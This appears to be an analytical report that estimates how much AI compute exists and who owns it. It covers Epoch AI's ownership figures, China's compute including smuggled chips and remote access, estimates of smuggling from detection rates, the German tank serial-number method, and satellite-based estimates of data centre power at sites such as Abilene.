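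Assigning the chips to owners requires more judgement. Nvidia has told investors several times that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts have estimated each company's share, and Epoch AI adjusts these estimates to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Analysts had put Meta at 11%, but Epoch AI raised the figure because a constant 11% would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a falling share of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which seems unlikely for a company building so many AI data centres.

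Large buyers also pay less per chip. If buyers with a share *h* of the market get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

$$\frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

The evidence is better for two other owners. The cloud company CoreWeave reported how many GPUs and megawatts of power it had when it went public, and Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For xAI, the AI company that SpaceX later absorbed, Epoch AI counts the chips that xAI's data centres could hold, about 550,000 H100e.

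Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about a quarter and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, excluding smuggled or rented chips. A separate Epoch AI estimate from customs records, published in October 2026, puts 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. This estimate counts chips by location rather than by owner, and American companies also own data centres abroad, so the 72% does not confirm the 71%.

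### The remainder as a bound on hidden capacity

Epoch AI puts chips it cannot assign to a named owner in a category called "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten use this category to set an upper limit on how much capacity could be hidden. They start from 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. That leaves 4.5 million, of which 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to everybody else.

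Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures in chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100e. The five large owners hold 71% of 20.2 million H100e, or 14.3 million, and adding the H100e held by CoreWeave and xAI gives 15.7 million, exactly the traced figure. The Chinese share is further evidence, because the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Epoch AI attributes to China come to about 3.2 million physical chips but only 1.16 million H100e. The mislabelling hardly affects their argument, since they measure hidden facilities in H100e too. But it would mislead a reader who took a million chips to mean a million Blackwells, which equal 2.5 million H100e.

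Their next step is weaker. They expect that more work could also trace much of the 4.5 million, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but they don't calculate it. Getting down to a million would require identifying the owners of 3.5 million H100e. Some of that is easy. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e, and Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the non-Chinese remainder. Nvidia also attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning national projects outside the United States, which largely overlap with those clouds.

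The remainder also includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to buyers outside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. So a million H100e is a reasonable guess at how much is really unaccounted for, but smuggling alone could exceed it.

A safer ceiling is the whole 4.5 million, with an allowance for errors in the count. The remainder is the difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either change it a lot. If the estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's chips were five percentage points too high, nearly 0.6 million of the 11.6 million H100e that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 would move into "Other". Chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track could add as many as 2 million more, although Meta and Microsoft own some of those.

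The ceiling also depends on whom the analyst suspects. Epoch AI knows that Chinese customers bought 1.12 million H100e but not which customers or where they put them, so an analyst worried about China should count all of it as possibly hidden. Tracing chips to an American company gives even less assurance, because knowing that Google owns 5 million H100e doesn't show where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had located facilities housing only 15% of the world total. The remainder therefore limits what an unknown owner could have but is little help in estimating what a known owner could conceal.

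### China, line by line

ChinaTalk applied the same approach to one country and added the compute that sales records don't show.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Accounts of Nvidia and AMD |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Known cases, scaled up by simulation |
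| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known foreign clusters, scaled up by simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate. About three-quarters of these chips are weakened H20s, and 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide until the first controls in October 2022. ChinaTalk assumes that about 198,000 went to China.

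Remote access is the largest component of the estimate and the least well supported. Its biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The simulation also multiplies the known projects by an allowance for undiscovered ones, and there is no good evidence for the size of that allowance. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Remote access makes up over a third of this total, compared with about a fifth in the newsletter's illustrative figures from November 2026.

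The upper limit of the smuggling estimate is seven times the lower one, and a single criminal case against people at the server maker Supermicro raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

ChinaTalk's overall range is wider than it needs to be. Its ends are very nearly the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits, as though all four estimates would be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4.0 million. The newsletter's separate count of Chinese workloads also came to about 2.8 million.

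The total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent remotely from Oracle and other foreign owners, which are already counted in those owners' holdings. Without these chips, China had about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's 20 million, which is close to the 10% from customs records.

It is also close to the 1.9 million H100e implied by the capacity China declared for March 2026, but the growth in the declared figure is harder to reconcile with the chip supply. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the official total rose by 1,094 exaflops, or about 1.1 million H100e. Huawei's output, smuggled chips and the last H20s for the whole of 2025, plus everything the smaller Chinese designers had ever sold, add up to roughly the same amount. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites the market research firm IDC, which had expected only 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025. Deliveries may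 have surged in early 2026, but it seems more likely that officials changed what they counted.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic line, but it publishes no sales figures for its Ascend chips. For 2024, most analysts put the number of 910B chips at 400,000 to 450,000, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Estimates for 2025 differ more. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The two totals are only 15% apart, but the 910C is more than twice as powerful as the 910B, so SemiAnalysis's projection amounts to about 550,000 H100e and Bernstein's to 390,000.

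The US Commerce Department's figure, which Moolenaar used in his letter, was far lower, at 200,000 chips of all kinds. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also been using TSMC processors and imported memory. Epoch AI relies mainly on SemiAnalysis's more detailed work and assumes 200,000 and 600,000, a total of 800,000 chips or about 530,000 H100e. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, now Epoch AI's central estimate, as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. The Council calculated that even this output would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

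The conversion to H100e is also uncertain, because Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for the 910C. Epoch AI assumes the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If it runs no faster at 8 bits, the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count are worth about 250,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

Memory probably limits Huawei's output more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. But each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory, and says the figure could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM. An estimate based on processor supply alone would overstate Huawei's output many times.

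Chips from smaller, publicly listed Chinese designers are easier to count. Cambricon's annual report gives 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices and adds some 25,000 data-centre chips from 2024, for a total of about 135,000. ChinaTalk used 170,000, but at 0.26 H100e per chip, the difference is only about 9,000 H100e.

### Chips that the method misses

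Sales records leave out stock that the vendor still holds. At the end of 2025 Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Other chips have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of CoreWeave's compute was waiting for electricity at the end of 2025. In an estimate of mobilisable compute, both the unsold and the idle chips are a kind of reserve.

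Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have failed or been retired. AI chips probably last three to six years, and more than half of the stock was sold in 2025, so the overcount is still small. It will grow if sales slow and the stock gets older. It could already be larger for smuggled chips, because Nvidia doesn't service them.

Epoch AI's ownership figures for China include chips from only one domestic designer, Huawei. ChinaTalk finds another 204,000 H100e from nine smaller ones, which would raise China's share from 5.5% to about 6.5%. Outside China, Epoch AI omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. It believes its omissions total less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but admits that its research on most of these companies was shallow.

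Its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other designers. Older chips add little, because the industry sold so few of them. But Epoch AI, ChinaTalk, and Koopmanschap and Barten all leave out gaming cards, which use the same basic technology, so the totals above would not include a cluster built from them.

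## Estimating chips that left the records

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. A chip smuggled there usually appears in its maker's accounts as an ordinary sale to a buyer outside China. Analysts see only the cases that prosecutors, journalists or customs officers uncover, and have to estimate the rest from them.

### From known cases to a total

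The basic calculation corrects the known cases twice, once for allegations that are wrong or exaggerated and once for smuggling that nobody has found:

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{observed cases} \times \text{share that are accurate}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI collected public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025 totalling about 282,000 H100e. Its central assumption is that these reports are 80% accurate, which leaves about 226,000 H100e. Dividing this by the detection rate, the share of real smuggling that comes to light, gives an estimate of total smuggling.

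| Detection rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million H100e |
| 25% | 902,000 H100e |
| 80% | 282,000 H100e |

All three rows use the same evidence, but the estimate varies eightfold depending on the guess about detection. At 80%, the two corrections happen to cancel, so the estimate equals the alleged quantity.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that authorities detect about 25% of chip smuggling. It drew on estimated detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers chip smuggling easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace the earlier shipments. The comparison with tax is weaker than it looks, because tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn how much evasion they normally miss, and nobody has such a sample of chip buyers.

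Using a single detection rate for every case is also a simplification, since large schemes probably attract more attention than small ones. Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. If investigators find 60% of large schemes by volume but only 10% of small ones (both invented figures), the total is about 576,000 H100e, compared with 902,000 at a uniform 25%.

The detection rate also depends on the search method. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for shipments that explicitly named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 that reached Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million, and said its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling would be worth nearly $12 billion at the prices in its largest case, so this search would have caught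 about a thousandth of it. Dividing the C4ADS total by 25% would apply a detection rate from a different kind of evidence.

### Epoch AI's diversion cases

Epoch AI's database covers diversion, when chips leave the legitimate supply chain, but leaves out attempts known to have failed. Even an updated version would therefore exclude the 72 servers that Malaysian customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, described in OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

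The largest entry is the Supermicro case, in which the US Department of Justice alleges that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s, which together amount to 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, in April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100e at the same prices, but it also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that reached China.

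The second-largest entry is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported about 50,000 more chips (111,000 H100e) than were found in its data centres. Nobody has shown that these chips went to China, so Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000. The other ten entries total roughly 30,000 H100e, and the smallest is a student with six chips. Very little of the database is proven. The Hao Global case includes a plea deal, but the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China in that case are only 0.6% of the total.

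Epoch AI then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws, as it did when converting OpenAI's gigawatts. The median for the diversion side is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is lower than the 902,000 from the simple calculation mainly because the simulation applies separate discounts for Supermicro and Megaspeed.

The study gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The note's figures fit a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve that Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. The median of such a curve is the square root of the product of the interval's ends, which is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28.3% for 10–80%.

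That makes the note's range more likely to be the input, but the published result fits the wider range slightly better. With the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges and 80% accuracy, the known cases amount to about 153,000 H100e. Dividing this by the median result of 530,000 implies a detection rate of about 29%. Only the model's code could confirm which range was used. The choice hardly affects the upper end of the estimate, because both ranges start at 10%, but the narrower range would raise the lower end by about a third.

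### The resale market

Every smuggled chip also has to reach a user in China, often through a dealer, which allows a second estimate:

$$\text{chips per year} = \frac{\text{vendors} \times \text{chips per vendor per year}}{\text{share of chips that go through vendors}}$$

Journalists supplied most of the evidence. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, many of whom had dozens of chips available each month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. This implied a total of around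 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and different sellers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI borrowed much of this part of its model from CNAS. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If both ranges are lognormal, the medians are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. But the expected total depends on the mean per vendor, which a few very large vendors raise to about 2,700 chips, giving a total of roughly 200,000. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors and scales the total up to include the rest.

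The range for 2025 is wider, at 20 to 200 vendors, because fewer reporters counted them. Epoch AI also allows for larger dealers from April to July, when the United States had banned exports of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that dealers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one firm.

The resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

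### The combined estimate and its rivals

Epoch AI averages the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. It estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

The combined median is close to the higher estimate, even though the lower one has more weight, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval. The lower limit of 290,000 is above that of either estimate because the average is very low only when both draws are low. This narrowing would be reasonable if the two estimates had independent errors, but they share several cases. An analyst who thinks one estimate may be wrong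 should keep more of the original spread, which gives an interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. This seems too confident, because its diversion estimate alone leaves about a one-in-five chance of a lower figure.

Epoch AI's comparison with the two earlier estimates shows medians and 90% intervals:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
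|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher in every row because it counts more chips and assumes that they are better. It assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% for CNAS, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s. Over both years, the higher chip count accounts for slightly more than half of the gap.

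ChinaTalk reached its total of 452,000 H100e by adding CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 to its own 312,000 H100e for 2025, which counts every 2024 chip as an H100. With CNAS's mix of chips, the total would be about 415,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also added the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together, as it did for China's total, so this range is too wide as well.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI built on the CNAS method. A mistake by CNAS about the number of vendors would therefore affect all three.

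Prosecutors have continued to bring cases, and by November 2026 the US government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentions the arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. Adding such cases to the 660,000 would double-count any chips that reached China before 2026, because the estimate already includes them as undetected. A new case raises both the observed quantity and the detection rate, so the total should change only if the case is larger or smaller than the model predicts.

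### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed rents out computing capacity in South-East Asian data centres and became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. Its case illustrates a simple material balance, an account of what came in, what went out and what is on hand. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

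A gap like this can have ordinary causes. The import total runs to November 2025, so any servers that arrived after Nvidia's visits would look missing. Others may have been in transit, in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could also have resold some lawfully. But the import figure is a minimum, so the real gap could be larger.

Investigators have not reached a public conclusion. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a November 2026 joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement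 announced no charges against Megaspeed.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it followed all export rules, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia said that month that its own review found no diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China. Neither reply, as reported, accounts for the 50,000 chips. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced an internal investigation, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026).

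Malaysia may be able to account for the missing chips. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry and customs officials are checking whether chips imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country. Companies have needed a permit to export such chips from Malaysia since July 2025, and the ministry says it never gave the subsidiary one. Any chips exported since then therefore left without permission, but earlier exports would not have needed that permit.

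The outcome matters a great deal to the national estimate, because Megaspeed alone contributes about 355,000 of the 902,000 H100e in the simple formula with 80% accuracy and 25% detection. The same chips could also be misclassified. Megaspeed's largest customer is Alibaba, and a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba uses counts as remote access. If some of the missing chips turn up in an overlooked Malaysian data centre, an analyst may already have included them in China's rented compute.

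### Two countries' records of one trade

Analysts can compare the exporting country's customs records with the importing country's to look for missing chips, even when no one has been caught diverting them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

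Smuggling would explain both the gap and its direction. These chips are legal to sell inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them, while an exporter breaking American or Malaysian rules has a reason to. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e.

But customs offices generally record an import by the country where the goods were made and an export by where they are going next. When a Malaysian factory sells a server to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to one of those places. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, notes that Wiwynn has mass-produced server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023. Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there by the end of 2024, with a monthly output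 of up to 5,000 racks. Many of these servers may contain no restricted chips.

Two other common causes are too small or too temporary to explain most of the difference. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, but this typically adds only a few percent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January are recorded in different years, but this effect would mostly cancel out over two years. Differences in how the two countries classify servers could matter more.

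An analyst could test the innocent explanation by adding in Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong and seeing how much of the gap disappears. The timing would also help, since a gap that opened when the Johor factories started production would favour that explanation, while one that opened when Washington tightened its rules would suggest smuggling. Until someone has done this, the evidence supports little more than Epoch AI's wording, that the data are "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

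A jump in Malaysia's imports is even weaker evidence, because Malaysia was building data centres quickly and buyers were hurrying to get hardware before a new American rule took effect. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier.

Adding any of this to the estimate from known cases could count the same chips twice. If the chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites went to China, they may already be part of the $3.2 billion.

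### Serial numbers and the German tank problem

Serial numbers can give a total without any guess about the detection rate. If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an analyst sees *k* of them at random, of which the highest is number *m*, the best simple estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

The highest number seen is almost always below the highest number made. To correct for this, the formula adds the average gap between the numbers in the sample, which should be about the size of the gap above the highest one. Suppose an army captures five tanks numbered 23, 61, 88, 104 and 140. The estimate is 140 + 28 − 1 = 167 tanks. With only five tanks, the true total could plausibly be as high as about 255. The typical error is roughly the total divided by the sample size, so with 20 tanks it would be about 5%.

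The problem is named after the Allied effort to estimate German arms production in the Second World War. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how analysts at the American embassy in London began in 1943 with markings from about 2,000 tyres, many from aircraft shot down over Britain. The analysts later estimated that Germany made 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943. German records show an average of 186,100 a month for that year. Other intelligence methods had given 900,000 to 1.2 million.

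For tanks they compared three estimates of average monthly production:

| Date | True figure (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high in the first row but within 10% in the other two. Conventional intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times the true figure in all three. Ruggles and Brodie blamed this overestimation on a "myth of German invincibility" that grew out of the quick victories in Poland and France.

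The formula alone was not enough, because the numbers on tank chassis had gaps. German officials gave manufacturers blocks of numbers and started a new hundred for each new model, which left some numbers unused. The analysts noticed that too many of the captured numbers fell in the lower part of a hundred. For one early tank, 37% ended in 00–25 and only 18% in 76–100, whereas each range would have held about a quarter if every block had been fully used. The analysts used this pattern to work out how many numbers had never been used.

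Gearbox serial numbers were easier to use because each type of tank had only one or two unbroken series. The analysts also estimated Panther production from the rubber-tyred wheels of just two captured tanks. Each tyre carried the number of the mould that made it, so they could estimate how many moulds there were, and British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce. They estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the true figure was 276.

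The failures are just as relevant to chips. Collectors in the field neglected assault guns, and the estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71% and 62% too low. For the V-1 flying bomb, the analysts had to count components, and they estimated that 18,000 bombs were made in June and July 1944. Probably no more than 6,000 were completed, because the factories had run short of sheet metal. Someone who counted AI processors while memory was scarce would make the same mistake. The first estimate for the V-2 rocket missed about 1,200 test rockets because they were numbered separately.

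The formula would be most useful for a chip maker that doesn't publish its output, such as Huawei. Analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. To apply the formula, analysts would need to know how Huawei assigns serial numbers and to collect them from a few dozen chips of each model, drawn from many customers and production dates. The formula doesn't work if the numbers are random or identify a batch or factory.

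Estimating a total from sampled serial numbers would not work directly for smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia doesn't number its chips by where they end up. A sample from China would at best give an estimate of Nvidia's total output, which is already fairly well known. A related method, capture–recapture, would help more. Suppose investigators have a list of 10,000 chips from known smuggling cases and then record the serial numbers of 500 smuggled chips found in China. If 40 of the 500 are on the list, the known cases make up about 8% of all smuggled chips, so the total is about 125,000.

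The 8% is a measured detection rate, whereas Epoch AI had to borrow its rate from tax evasion and fraud. To measure the rate in practice, Nvidia or its server makers would have to match serial numbers to first buyers, using a sample from many Chinese dealers and data centres. Photographs from online listings would be easier to get, but they over-represent the stock of the most active dealers, which may come from one or two large schemes.

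## Estimating capacity from satellite images, cooling and power

Even chips that are not accurately declared need electricity, and they turn nearly all of it into heat. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips therefore needs large-scale power and cooling equipment. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, so an analyst can count it and estimate how many chips are inside the building.

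### Finding and recognising a site

The search for a data centre usually begins with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's database of AI data centres, lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and older databases as its main leads. Epoch AI once read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It scanned the county on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres across, show cleared land and new roofs, but counting equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less.

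From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three features together:

- **Cooling units** are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators** are long boxes without fans, usually in a neat row beside the building.
- **A substation** connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with metal frames and cables, but in China and the Gulf it is often inside a building of its own.

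The next step depends on the type of cooling unit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have a grid of many small ones. The small fans are distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. This is probably too pessimistic for large new sites, because a building full of AI servers needs far more cooling than one full of ordinary servers. But analysts who rely on visible cooling equipment could miss some AI data centres. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's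 cooling model doesn't cover this design.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

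$$\text{facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

The cooling overhead is slightly more than one, because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity rather than the average over a period. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence.

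One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check this against a permit document, which states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

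$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}$$

The match is within 1%, but it confirms only how much heat the towers could remove. The building's computers probably draw much less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, and a cooling overhead of 1.1 or 1.2 is too small to explain the gap between that figure and the cooling capacity. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may run well below their nominal rating. An analyst who applied the first formula to the 210.5 MW, with an overhead of 1.1, would get 191 MW of IT power, 2.4 times Epoch AI's figure for the building.

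### Six estimates for Abilene

The best-documented site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. It is the first data centre of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large sites. Epoch AI has six sources for the site's power, some direct reports and others based on the cooling equipment or the chips. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

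The chip count shows why the choice fell near the bottom of the range. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the site's developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Each of these needs 2,090 W, including its share of the server and network, so

$$50{,}000 \times 2{,}090 \text{ W} = 104.5 \text{ MW of IT power}, \qquad 104.5 \times 1.4 \approx 146 \text{ MW of facility power}$$

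Epoch AI chose almost exactly this figure, and it considers chip counts more trustworthy than cooling estimates. Abilene is therefore a good example of combining sources but a poor test of the cooling model, because the developer had already disclosed enough to work out the capacity. Few developers disclose this much, and Chinese or military operators are even less likely to.

Abilene also shows how quickly an estimate goes out of date. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 250,000 H100e. Its update, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), gave 421 MW of IT power and 509,000 H100e. At that point, four of the eight buildings had walls and roofs but were still being fitted out, so an analyst who counted roofs would have estimated twice the running capacity. By 1 November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e.

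Images can test a declared timetable in the same way. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame still looked incomplete in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

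### Permits, substations and turbines

Power equipment provides a second estimate that doesn't depend on the cooling model. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this relationship is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites, where operators sometimes install much less backup.

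Substations can also help in estimating a site's power capacity. At Colossus 1, the Tennessee site that Anthropic now rents, the local utility published the planned capacity of one new substation as 150 MW. Satellite images show another of roughly the same size, which suggests a further 150 MW. The power supply that the utility later announced was consistent with this.

Permits describe what an operator may build, which can differ from what it has built. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an aerial survey in April 2025 photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, while the available permits covered 15. An estimate of on-site generation based on those permits would have missed 20 of the 35 turbines.

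### How wrong the estimates are

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW therefore corresponds to a range of 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. This error is smaller than the equipment data would suggest. The same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and a satellite image doesn't show the fan speed.

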